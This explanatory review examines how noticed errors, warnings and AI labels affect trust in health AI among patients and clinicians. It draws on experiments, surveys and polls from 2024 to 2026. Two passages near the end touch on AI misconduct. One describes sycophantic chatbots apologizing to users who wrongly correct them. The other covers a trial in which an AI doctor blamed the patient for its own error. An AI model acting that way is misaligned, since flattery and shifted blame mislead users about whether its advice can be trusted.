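Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which people deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own judgment. The researchers had expected this of laypeople, but they also found it among physicians. A hospital could ask doctors to record a diagnosis before they see the model's answer, but this would use up some of the time the model is supposed to save.

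The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if AI rarely errs, and so miss the errors it does make. Parasuraman and Riley used the term "abuse" of automation for automating a task without due regard for how it affects human performance. A hospital comes close to this if it installs a model that is nearly always right, gives doctors no extra time to check it and relies on them to catch its errors.

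### Cues that point to errors

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested two cues meant to reduce physicians' over-reliance on AI. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of the recommendation for each case, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families.

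Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small or substantial. The group received both cues together, so it's unclear which of them helped. The gain can't be compared directly with the 14.0 points lost in the earlier trial, because the physicians and the model were different and this trial had no group with error-free recommendations.

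The physicians may not have become better at noticing errors themselves, since three other models checked the recommendation and flagged possible errors for them. This works only if those models do not make the same error.

Half the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so a warning had a good chance of being right. In a clinic where errors are rare, most warnings could be false alarms, as with the detectors of false claims. Parasuraman and Riley identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse, often because designers had not considered how rare the problem was. A trial with errors in one case in fifty would be a better test but would need far more cases.

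### Missed errors and false suspicions

Errors erode trust only if people notice them. Users probably notice blatant errors, but they may well miss plausible ones. In the trials, even trained people often acted on wrong advice.

Users also suspect errors where there are none. Suppose that a chatbot gets 10% of its answers wrong and its users judge them as accurately as Denecke and Gabarron's participants did. Out of 100 answers, they would dispute about 6 of the 10 wrong ones and 12 of the 90 right ones. Two thirds of the errors they thought they had found would not be errors. If the developer then cut the error rate to 2%, users would dispute about 1 wrong answer and 13 right ones:

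| Answers that are wrong | Wrong answers disputed | Right answers disputed | Total disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 100 | 5.8 | 12.2 | 18.0 |
| 2 in 100 | 1.2 | 13.3 | 14.5 |

The chatbot would make 80% fewer errors, but users would notice only about 20% fewer, so their trust might hardly change.

A chatbot could look more accurate than it is if its errors are plausible. Participants in the experiment by Shekar and colleagues rejected about 13% of the low-accuracy answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones. If users rejected wrong and correct answers at those rates, they would dispute only about 6 of every 100 answers from a chatbot that got 10 wrong, and most of the disputed answers would be correct.

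People who trust automation more sometimes notice more of its failures. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53.4% of a system's failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. People may trust a health chatbot because it is reliable or because its errors are hard to see, and researchers cannot tell which from trust alone. A tool that helped people notice more errors might lower their trust and still make them safer.

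## What noticed errors do to trust

The argument that errors erode trust in health AI assumes that people trust a system less once they notice its errors. The best-known evidence for this comes from forecasting. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, such as forecasts of how well business students would do. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including wrong ones, were less willing to bet on it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

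Later work did not find the general dislike of algorithms that the name "algorithm aversion" suggests. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Those participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts, even slightly. Chatbot users have some similar control, because they can ask again or follow only part of the advice, so a chatbot's errors may put them off less than a forecasting model's would.

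The forecasting experiments also differ from health advice because participants learned the true outcome, so they could not miss an error. Giving up the algorithm was a mistake in those experiments because the alternative was worse. The 2016 paper cites a survey of 240 firms in which those that used algorithms for forecasting made fewer errors. Patients who give up on a chatbot are probably better off if they see a doctor instead, but probably not if they guess.

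### A user who keeps count

To judge whether people overreact to errors, it helps to know how someone would react who simply kept count. Suppose a user expects 90% of a chatbot's answers to be right, and holds this expectation as firmly as if she had already seen nine right answers and one wrong one. Statisticians write such an expectation as Beta(9,1), and its mean is 9/(9+1), or 0.90. Each answer that seems right adds one to the first number, and each error she notices adds one to the second. After $r$ answers that seem right and $w$ noticed errors, her expectation is

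$\text{mean}=\dfrac{9+r}{10+r+w}$

| Errors noticed in ten answers | New expectation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.80 |

A user who expects one error in ten answers doesn't lose trust when she notices one. She counts any error she misses as a right answer, so if three of the ten were wrong and she noticed only one, she would still expect 90% accuracy. Noticing all three would have lowered her expectation to 80%.

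One error lowers this user's trust from 0.90 to 0.82, while one right answer raises it only to 0.91. Anyone who expects mostly right answers should react more strongly to an error, because it is more surprising, although psychologists call a stronger reaction to failures "negativity bias." The more answers she sees, the less each new one changes her trust, and the order of the answers doesn't affect her final level of trust.

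### Pharmacists who rated their trust after every answer

Real reactions to an error can be far larger than this. In Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition Technology*, 50 licensed US pharmacists compared photographs of filled medicine bottles with reference pictures. An image-recognition system, not a language model, gave its own result for each bottle. After each of 200 checks with the system, the pharmacists learned whether they and the system had been right, then rated their trust in it from 0 to 100. The system is normally about 98.5% accurate, but the researchers picked images that lowered its accuracy to 79% so that the pharmacists would see many errors.

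Trust rose by an average of 2.98 points after a correct verdict and fell by 15.80 after an error. The fall is about five times the rise, the same ratio expected from a user who bases her trust on a count of right and wrong verdicts and expects 84% to be right. Users therefore overreacted mainly in how far their trust fell, rather than in the imbalance between falls and rises. After 50 verdicts at this level of accuracy, the counting user who started from Beta(9,1) would lose only about 1.3 percentage points from one more error.

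The model also gives a rough estimate of how much past experience the pharmacists were using. If an expectation is based on $n$ past answers, its rise after a right answer and its fall after a wrong one add up to $1/(n+1)$. If a trust rating can stand in for an expected percentage, the pharmacists' total is about 0.19 and $n$ is only about 4, so they reacted as if they remembered only the last few bottles.

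Someone who forgets quickly should also regain trust quickly, and the pharmacists probably did. Over 100 verdicts, 79 average rises and 21 average falls would lower trust by about 96 points, from complete trust almost to zero, so the averages must leave out some large recoveries. Kim and colleagues excluded extreme changes as outliers, which may well have included sudden rebounds after an error. The falls also shrank by about 0.4 points with each error, as the model predicts.

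Some kinds of error reduce trust more than others. When the system wrongly rejected a correctly filled bottle, trust fell by 16 to 18 points on average. When it wrongly approved a bottle with the wrong pills, trust fell by 10 to 13 points, although only this error could poison a patient. (The paper's counts for the two kinds of error look swapped, so this comparison is less reliable than the overall one.) Trust fell most when pharmacists had correctly accepted a bottle and the system interrupted them with a message that it disagreed. When the system made the same mistaken rejection as the pharmacist and showed no message, trust fell by about 11 points, though this happened fewer than 30 times.

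These pharmacists seem to have lost at least as much trust because the system was annoying as because it was dangerous. But in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (2025), an earlier study of similar technology, one pharmacist lost less trust over false rejections because the AI "should be there as a cautionary tool." That study also found that when the system displayed its uncertainty, pharmacists' trust depended less on their previous rating and more on the current bottle. This is an improvement only if trust rises when the system is right and falls when it is wrong, which the correlation between successive ratings does not measure.

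Disagreement need not reduce trust if the user can see the reason for it. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that predicts patients' risks from their records and shows which findings drove the prediction. The 16 clinicians who used it did not necessarily trust it less when it contradicted them, if the evidence looked plausible. But they became more confident in their diagnoses while their accuracy stayed about the same, so plausible evidence may have reassured them more than it should have.

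### Nurses who learned of every error

The closest test of repeated errors in written medical advice is a pilot study, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, October 2026). The team recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians through an online panel. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. In 11 of the cases, the advice was deliberately wrong.

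For each case, participants accepted or rejected the advice, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it. The average of these three ratings is the study's measure of trust. After rating the advice, participants learned whether it had been right and gained or lost 10 points accordingly.

Clinicians' trust fell by an average of 0.027 points per case, or about half a point from the first case to the last. After 10 right answers and 11 wrong ones, the user who started from Beta(9,1) would expect 61% of answers to be right, down from 90%. That is a fall of 29% of the scale, compared with about 9% for the clinicians. The comparison is rough because ratings are not probabilities and the clinicians started at only about 5 out of 7. Still, the clinicians seem to have lowered their trust less over the 21 cases than the number of errors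 justified, whereas the pharmacists reacted too strongly to each error. Both results would make sense if people judge a system mainly by its latest answers.

The decline also appeared in only one of two series of cases. Half the participants saw series A and half saw series B. Both series had the same number of errors and began with four right recommendations followed by two wrong ones, but the order differed later.

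| | Series A | Series B |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | None | 45 seconds per case |
| Participants with over ten years' experience | 13 of 34 | 25 of 34 |
| Average trust, first case | 5.04 | 4.80 |
| Average trust, last case | 3.21 | 4.32 |
| Change in trust per case, after adjustment | −0.056 | +0.004 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Correct advice rejected | 15.3% | 17.6% |

Both series had the same number of errors, so that number cannot explain why trust fell in series A but not in series B. The cases, the order of the errors, the time limit or the participants' experience might explain it, but these all varied together, so their separate effects are unknown. The study also had no group with a mostly accurate AI, so tiredness or boredom could explain the fall in series A.

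Trust fell in series A, but reliance barely differed between the series, and participants in series A accepted almost exactly as much wrong advice as those in series B. Across both series, participants accepted half the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16.5% of the correct ones (112 of 680). When correct advice returned at the 17th case, 53 of the 68 participants accepted it, so the errors had not made people dismiss the system altogether.

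Before they learned which advice was correct, the clinicians trusted wrong advice less than correct advice, by 0.77 points. This gap was larger than the decline in trust over all 21 cases, so whether the current advice was correct affected their trust more than the system's record did. The gap did not clearly widen as the cases went on, so even with feedback after every answer, the clinicians showed no clear sign of getting better at telling good advice from bad. Denecke and Gabarron also found much lower trust in inaccurate chatbot advice, with no clear effect of age or health literacy.

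Choudhury and colleagues' rejection figures for series B are too high because they count as rejections 50 decisions that went unrecorded when the time ran out. Without those decisions, participants accepted 51.7% of the wrong advice and rejected 13.2% of the correct advice.

The study's other limits matter more. Its AI was right less than half the time, far below what current models achieve on common complaints, and people may react differently to an error that comes once in fifty answers. GPT-4 drafted the cases using a 2010 textbook, and a single physician approved them. Most participants were nurses, who don't ordinarily make all the diagnoses in primary care, and nobody verified their credentials. Participants also learned within a minute whether the advice was right, which few clinicians do outside an experiment.

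### What users report

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports an online survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, conducted from December 2024 to January 2025. The survey had many open-ended questions about ChatGPT and covered general use, not health. Asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% of users reported no change, 20% a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss.

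Some of the 49% had little to react to, because 18% of users had never knowingly encountered a hallucination and another 14% were unsure whether they had. Others had trusted ChatGPT so little from the start that they had no trust to lose. The 31% is also hard to interpret, because the survey included an example of a hallucination, and some people lost trust when they saw it. One wrote that they now felt insecure about every answer AI had ever given, a one-time reaction to learning that such errors exist.

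Ryser and colleagues conclude that users adjusted their trust to the situation instead of trusting ChatGPT less overall. About one in ten described trusting it less when more was at stake, and a quarter decided whether to check an answer on similar grounds. This is sensible, but it depends more on how much harm an error could do than on how likely the error is. A user can check every answer about her medicines without knowing how often the answers are wrong. Users also gave contradictory accounts. Some claimed to verify everything but accepted ChatGPT's summaries unchecked, so records of what users did would be better evidence than their own descriptions.

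### Whether the loss lasts

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, reports "trust collapse" after errors even when the medical AI was still performing as well as anyone should have expected. This finding comes from two studies, a simulation of intensive care and an experiment in radiography. Of the 57 studies in the review that measured trust, 41 used people's own ratings and only 6 measured whether trust matched the AI's performance.

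Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, found five studies of trust after errors, with conflicting results. In two, people felt that a human can learn from a mistake in a way that an AI cannot, which would make an AI's errors harder to forgive. A third compared an AI assistant with a human one and found no difference in how much people forgave them or regained trust. A fourth reported that bad experiences with earlier technology can put clinicians off new AI systems. This is some evidence that distrust spreads from one system to another, but the study relied on interviews and did not follow anyone's trust over time.

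Experiments with other kinds of automation also give conflicting results. Choudhury and colleagues cite work by Rittenberg and colleagues in which people were slow to regain trust after a system performed badly, and sometimes trusted it less even as it improved. The order of good and bad answers would not matter to a user who simply counted them. In an experiment by Kahr and colleagues, by contrast, trust grew as people received more advice from an accurate model.

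It is unclear how long users should distrust a chatbot after noticing an error, because an error by last year's model is weak evidence about the current one. If the new model is better, a user who forgets old errors may judge its reliability more accurately than one who remembers them all. None of these studies followed the same users for months to record which errors they noticed and whether they then avoided that chatbot, all chatbots or neither. Researchers would need to do this to find out how people respond to errors over time.

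### Warnings about AI

People who haven't encountered an error can also lose trust if someone warns them. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment with 500 US adults. One group saw only the usual line that AI can make mistakes. The other four groups read cards describing specific risks, each with an example of a bad answer to a health question. The cards covered either the risks of language models in general or risks to health in particular, with or without an explanation of how the models work. Everyone then saw the same five conversations, on subjects such as diabetes, loneliness and arthritis, with unedited answers from GPT-5.2.

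Trust averaged 3.13 out of 5 in the group that saw the usual disclaimer and 2.73 in the groups that read the cards. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones, but explaining how models work had no clear additional effect. The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Confidence averaged 3.97 with the disclaimer and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

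Nobody graded the chatbot's answers, which were identical for all groups, so it is unknown whether the lower trust score (2.73, compared with 3.13) better matched the chatbot's reliability. Zhou and colleagues point out that without the cards, the people who knew least about language models trusted them most, and that the cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed participants. That would be an improvement if the better-informed participants had judged the chatbot's reliability correctly. But the study measured knowledge with two quiz questions about language models, and a person can answer both correctly without knowing how often GPT-5.2 is wrong about diabetes.

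The cards did affect some uses more than others. Compared with the disclaimer group, people who read them leaned less toward chatbots and more toward ordinary web search for medical questions and for help living with a condition. Their preference for chatbots as emotional company did not change. Readers therefore distinguished somewhat between tasks, although a chatbot can also do harm as a companion.

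In their written comments, many participants said they would check important information, but few described what they would check or how. Some drew new false conclusions from the warnings. One thought an example about privacy meant that the AI could retrieve a real person's medical records. The experiment ended the same day and did not record what anyone did with an answer, so it cannot show whether the warnings would have stopped someone from following bad advice a month later.

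### How an AI doctor accounts for its mistake

*Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (Chen, Luo and Yin, 2025) tested ways for an AI doctor to regain trust after an error. The 512 participants came from a Chinese survey platform, and nearly all had used an AI doctor at least five times. They rated their trust, then imagined asking an AI doctor about fish oil and receiving advice that conflicted with what they knew. Average trust fell from 5.35 to 3.19 out of 7. After they read the rest of the conversation, in which the AI doctor accounted for the mistake, trust rose to 3.88, recovering about a third of the loss.

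The conversations varied in three ways. The AI doctor blamed either its own retrieval of inaccurate information or the patient for giving too little information. It then offered either sympathy or information, including a dose and links. It appeared as either a human-like doctor or an ordinary ChatGPT window. The table shows average trust at the end.

| Who the AI doctor blamed | What it offered | Ordinary chat window | Human-like doctor |
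|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | Information | 4.11 | 3.89 |
| Itself | Sympathy | 3.82 | 4.13 |
| The patient | Information | 3.36 | 3.73 |
| The patient | Sympathy | 3.61 | 4.38 |

On average, taking the blame, offering sympathy and looking human each raised trust slightly, by 0.2 to 0.3 points. But trust was highest for a human-like AI doctor that blamed the patient and offered sympathy. Each group had only about 64 people, so that doctor's lead over the next best may be due to chance. In every group, the AI doctor explained its mistake, so some of the recovery in trust might have happened without an explanation.

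Trust varied with the AI doctor's manner and appearance, even though the doctor made the same mistake in every version and participants had no evidence that it would do better next time. Trust was slightly higher after sympathy than after information, although only the information gave the patient something to check.

Language models can easily produce any of these replies, and sycophantic ones may apologize to a user who wrongly corrects them. A chatbot's apology is therefore poor evidence that it has found a mistake, let alone fixed one. A more useful experiment would have people use two AI doctors for a while, one that corrects the fault and one that only apologizes for it, and then compare how much they trusted each.

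## Trust in health AI among the public and clinicians

If noticing errors caused a lasting loss of trust in health AI generally, polls should eventually show it. Between 2024 and 2026, Americans asked AI about their health far more often, so they had more chances to encounter errors. Over the same period, their trust in health AI rose slightly or fell, depending on the poll question.

### Growing use

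In May 2026, 29% of US adults told KFF (2026) that they used AI for health information and advice at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024. The share who said they never did fell from 63% to 41%. The 2026 question covered "AI tools or chatbots," while KFF describes the 2024 one as being about chatbots. Some people might count the summaries above Google's search results as an AI tool but not a chatbot, so the new wording may account for some of the rise.

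The wording of a poll question can greatly affect how many people report using AI for health information. About ten weeks before the May poll, 32% of adults told KFF (2026) that they had done so in the past year. In May, 59% said they used it at least "occasionally." Use is very unlikely to have nearly doubled in ten weeks, but someone who had asked a chatbot about a rash once could easily choose "occasionally." A Pew Research Center poll found that only 22% had used chatbots for health information, according to Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026). The level of use is therefore uncertain, but the rise is better established because KFF asked nearly the same question twice.

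People can use AI more for health without trusting it more. In a KFF poll, 65% of those who had used it for health said a major reason was that they wanted a quick answer. Only 18% said a major reason was that they thought the information was as reliable as a health care provider's.

### Trust depends on the question

In the March 2026 poll, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health information trusted it to be reliable, compared with 18% of those who had not. Users made up 29% of adults, so trust among all adults was about

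$0.29\times 69\%+0.71\times 18\%\approx 33\%$

This agrees with the "one-third" that Health Populi's *Consumers Using AI for Health Especially Motivated When People Lack Access* (2026) reports from the same poll. The figure was 29% in 2024, but the difference is within the polls' margins of error, so trust among all adults may not have changed. The 69% can't be compared with the 36% of AI users who trusted chatbots for health in 2024, because the 2024 group included people who had used AI only for other things, such as recipes.

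The gap in trust between users and non-users doesn't prove that using AI builds trust, because people who already trust it are more likely to try it and those who lost trust may have stopped using it. Someone who quit after a bad answer now counts as a non-user, so errors could have driven many people away without lowering trust among the remaining users. But the share of people who never use AI for health fell sharply, which means that many more people started than stopped.

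A West Health-Gallup poll found much less trust than KFF did. PBS reported that only about a third of adults who had recently used AI for health information trusted its accuracy. The answer options probably explain much of the difference. West Health-Gallup's *Trust in accuracy of AI-generated health information* includes the option "neither trust nor distrust," while KFF counted people who trusted AI "a fair amount" as trusting it. A user who finds chatbots useful but checks their answers could reasonably pick either.

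A January 2026 poll of 1,007 adults commissioned by Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) found that 42% were open to AI being part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. Angus Reid Forum USA's *Americans Skip the Bot Doc* (2026) reports that trust in AI in health care fell from 52% to 44%, based on a market research study of 1,043 Americans.

| Poll | Question | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | Uses AI for health at least monthly | 17% | 29% |
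| KFF | Trusts AI for reliable health information | 29% | About 33% |
| Ohio State | Open to AI in their own care | 52% | 42% |
| Ohio State | Believes AI can make some health processes more efficient | 64% | 55% |
| Angus Reid | Trusts AI in health care | 52% | 44% |

The ten-point fall in Ohio State's polling is too large to be sampling error if the 2024 poll was about the same size. It can be consistent with KFF's result, because a woman may be willing to ask ChatGPT about her cholesterol but object to her hospital using AI to read her mammogram. She controls the conversation with ChatGPT and can ignore its answers, while the hospital may use AI without telling her.

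Ravi Tripathi, Ohio State's chief health informatics officer, attributes the fall in openness to the usual cycle of hype and disappointment and expects openness to recover within two to five years, though two polls are too few to confirm such a cycle. His center's release also reports that 51% of adults had used AI for an important health decision without consulting a professional. The 51% is probably a share of AI users rather than of all adults, since only 32% of adults told KFF a few weeks later that they had used AI for health information in the past year.

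None of these published results separates people who noticed an error from people who did not, so even a real decline in trust might be unrelated to errors.

Americans have become more confident that they can tell true from false in health information from AI. In 2024, 42% were confident and 56% were not (Presiado, Montero and colleagues, 2024, *KFF Health Misinformation Tracking Poll*). In May 2026, 56% were confident, and the share was 69% among people who used AI at least monthly (KFF, 2026). The 2024 question asked about information from chatbots in general, so the 14-point rise may partly reflect the change in the question. The polls also measured confidence rather than skill, and users who miss plausible errors may grow more confident because they have rarely noticed a chatbot making a mistake.

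### Privacy and new users

Some people may distrust health AI because they worry about the privacy of their data. In March 2026, 77% of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools. Most users shared this concern, yet 41% of them had uploaded personal medical information such as test results. Privacy concerns are therefore a poor explanation for the gap in trust between users and non-users. They could explain why people became less open to AI in their own care only if they grew between 2024 and 2026, and these polls don't show whether they did.

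Trust among users of health AI can also fall without anyone changing their mind, if less trusting people start using it. Suppose that 17 people in 100 use AI for health and 80% of them trust it. If another 12 start using it because they can't get a doctor's appointment, and half of those trust it, trust among users falls from 80% to about 68%. In fact, 18% of users told KFF that lacking a regular provider or an appointment was a major reason for turning to AI, and the figure was 38% among users under 30. This effect can't explain the declines in the Ohio State and Angus Reid polls, which covered the general public, but it could mislead anyone who tracks trust only among users.

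### Distrust of the AI label

People may also trust advice less simply because they think it came from AI. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) tested this in two experiments with 2,280 people. Everyone read the same four answers, on quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT drafted the answers, and a physician edited them and checked their accuracy. The researchers told participants that the answers came from a physician, an AI chatbot, or the two working together.

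Participants rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic if they thought AI was involved, even if they thought a physician was involved too. In the first experiment, the AI label lowered reliability ratings by 0.28 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who saw the physician label would give a higher rating than a random person who saw the AI label about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. In the second experiment, people were also less willing to follow advice with an AI label. But when they could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers, 18.5% did so for the AI chatbot and 19.3% for the physician, which was not a detectable difference.

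*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) reports how credible 1,502 US adults found health advice attributed to different sources in July 2025. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated advice 3.53 when it was attributed to a human nurse, 3.21 when it was attributed to ChatGPT and 3.13 when it was attributed to an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, so describing the AI as a medical specialist did not raise its rating.

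Counterintuitive advice lost about as much credibility as advice labeled as coming from AI. Participants rated advice that matched common expectations 3.46 and accurate but counterintuitive advice 3.12, regardless of its stated source. The gap was wider for chest discomfort, where the counterintuitive advice was to treat acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. A chatbot could therefore lose trust by giving accurate advice that contradicts its users' false beliefs. For example, a grandmother who remembered the old guidance might well think a chatbot was wrong to recommend introducing peanuts early to a high-risk baby.

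These experiments don't fully separate distrust of the label from experience of errors, because participants may have met AI errors before or read about them. But Landrum and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI tools rated the sources as slightly more competent, with no clear difference between human and AI sources, so their experience had evidently not turned them against AI in particular. The label effects may also be smaller in everyday life, because people skimming a web page may not notice the label. Landrum and colleagues excluded anyone who couldn't identify the source of the advice, as Reis and colleagues did in their second experiment.

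Dislike of the label can explain why trust in health AI is low, but it can explain a decline in trust only if the dislike has grown. A company could also eliminate every error and still face some distrust because of the label.

### Falling confidence in health institutions

Trust in AI might have declined along with trust in health institutions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that confidence in the CDC as a source of trustworthy public health information fell from 72% in September 2024 to 61% in August 2026. Confidence in the Food and Drug Administration fell from 73% to 59%, and in the National Institutes of Health from 74% to 61%. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since the declines occurred in 2025, between Ohio State's two polls.

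But people would encounter AI in their own care through a doctor or hospital, and confidence in personal health care providers barely changed, from 88% to 87%. In another KFF survey, according to Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*, the share who trusted their doctor to make the right recommendations fell from 93% to 85% between 2023 and 2025. The two surveys cover different years and measure different kinds of trust. For example, a patient may trust her doctor's information about measles but not his choice of blood pressure pill.

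Distrust of medicine might push people toward AI. In the experiment by Landrum and colleagues, people who were more skeptical of medicine (believing, for example, that they understood their health better than most doctors) rated the AI nurse as more competent. The correlation was weak (0.18) and did not appear for ChatGPT. KFF has found that people who often use AI for health information are more likely to believe several false claims about vaccines, as are people without a health care provider they trust. If some people turn to chatbots because they have lost faith in doctors, falling trust in institutions could increase the use of health AI, and perhaps trust in it.

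### Physicians and nurses

Physicians' use of AI has grown much faster than their enthusiasm for it. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* repeated questions from its 2023 and 2024 surveys.

| Physicians who | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI for at least one task in their practice | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| See an advantage for patient care | 65% | 69% | 76% |
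| Feel more excited than concerned | 30% | 35% | 37% |

In its summary, the association says that over 80% of physicians use AI, but that figure includes the 9% who were uncertain which AI tools their practice offered. The list of tasks also grew from 15 to 17, which may have raised the latest figure slightly.

The survey doesn't measure trust directly, and physicians can be excited about a tool that writes their notes without trusting it to diagnose patients. The share of physicians using AI to summarize medical research and standards of care grew most, from 13% in 2024 to 39% in 2026. The share using it to help with diagnosis rose only from 12% to 17%. Physicians seem to rely on AI mainly for tasks where they can check its work, although a wrong summary of a guideline can also harm a patient.

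Many of physicians' reservations about AI don't depend on having seen an error. Physicians ranked clear liability rules highest among the regulations that would increase their trust and make them more likely to adopt AI. About 70% worried that students and residents would lose skills, and 28% worried about losing their own. Physicians' use of AI grew and their attitudes toward it improved overall, the opposite of what we would expect if disillusionment were widespread. But the respondents may have been unusually interested in AI, and physicians who tried it and stopped may not have responded.

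Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients* (2026) reports that the share of nurses who use AI several times a day doubled from 16% to 32% in a year, while the share of physicians rose from 10% to 38%. These figures measure use rather than trust, the 2026 survey covered only 355 clinicians, and Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate Expert AI.

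### Whether distrust spreads to doctors

Patients who lose trust in AI might also come to distrust doctors, especially those who use it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ding and Wang, 2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion from 48 interviews and a survey of 546 people in China. Everyone in the survey had used AI to interpret symptoms and had seen a doctor or other health professional within the previous six months.

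Most interviewees said that AI had maintained or strengthened their trust in doctors. One person with stomach pain had suspected a virus, but the AI and the doctor both attributed the pain to recent meals, and their agreement made the doctor more convincing. Others used AI after an appointment to understand a hurried explanation. In the survey, people who rated the AI's explanations more highly also tended to trust physicians more, with a correlation of 0.49.

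That correlation also means that people who thought poorly of the AI trusted physicians less, so it is equally consistent with bad chatbot answers making people doubt doctors. More likely, some people are more trusting than others or tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. Ding and Wang surveyed everyone only once, used a convenience sample and did not adjust for other differences between people. The AI consultation and the medical visit could also concern different illnesses.

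One interview shows how an accurate AI answer can reduce trust in a doctor. A patient had radiating pain, which the AI said could be shingles. The first doctor saw no rash and recommended a breast examination, which found nothing wrong. After another doctor confirmed that shingles can cause such pain, the patient trusted the first doctor less. This may have been unfair, since ruling out a breast problem can be good practice when a patient has no rash. The patient still went to doctors for confirmation and treatment.

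The label experiments are better evidence that distrust of AI can extend to doctors who use it. Participants rated the same advice lower when they thought it came from a physician working with AI than from a physician working alone. Reis and colleagues did not show participants an error or ask whether they trusted physicians in general, so the result concerns only the specific advice participants rated. Still, a doctor who tells patients that AI helped write a message may lose some credibility even if the message is correct.

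Patients also tend not to tell doctors about their own AI use. In the American Medical Association's survey, 30% of physicians believed most of their patients were probably using AI for health questions, but only 8% said most of their patients disclosed it. One person told Ding and Wang about hiding AI use in case the doctor took it as a sign of mistrust. Doctors can't correct what a chatbot said if they don't know about it.

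### When lower trust protects patients and when it costs them

Lower trust in a chatbot protects patients when it stops them from following bad advice, but harms them when they reject good advice and do something worse instead. For example, a man on warfarin is safer if he distrusts a chatbot's recommendation of ibuprofen and asks a pharmacist. But if the chatbot correctly tells him that black stools can mean internal bleeding, he could die if he distrusts the warning and ignores it.

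An experiment with endoscopists shows how much good advice people can reject. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) had 22 endoscopists look for cancerous and precancerous tissue in videos of Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. They did this with and without an AI system that highlights suspicious areas. The system analyzes images and is not a language model. The table compares the 1,034 decisions they made with AI to their answers without it.

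| Endoscopist's answer | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI, right with it | 629 | 50 |
| Wrong without AI, right with it | 86 | 5 |
| Right without AI, wrong with it | 11 | 20 |
| Wrong without AI, wrong with it | 154 | 79 |

The endoscopists were right in 69% of decisions without AI and 74% with it, while the AI alone was right in 85%. In 165 decisions, or nearly 16%, they answered wrongly even though the AI was right. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a right answer only 20 times. If they had always followed the AI, they would have corrected those 165 decisions but changed 55 others from right to wrong, for a net gain of 110 correct decisions.

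They were also not very good at judging when to defer to the AI. They switched to the right answer in 36% of cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right (86 of 240), and to the wrong answer in 29% of cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong (20 of 70). Trusting the AI more would have improved their overall accuracy because it was usually right, but getting better at telling when it was right would have improved their accuracy further.

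Roser and colleagues say participants rejected the AI's advice because of algorithm aversion, but distrust may not be the main reason. In a survey afterward, participants rated the AI's predictions as fairly trustworthy, at 3.81 out of 5 for harmless tissue and 3.44 for dangerous tissue. When asked why they had disregarded the AI, they often said only that it "did not feel right." Some highlighted areas also flickered on and off, which may have made them less convincing. More than half the videos showed cancerous or precancerous tissue, far more than an endoscopist would see in routine checks, so the balance between useful warnings and false alarms would differ in a clinic.

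The physicians in the NOHARM study similarly left out useful recommendations made by a language model. Both studies show that under-use can make decisions worse, but neither shows that earlier errors caused the under-use. The participants in both were also physicians, who could rely on their own training.

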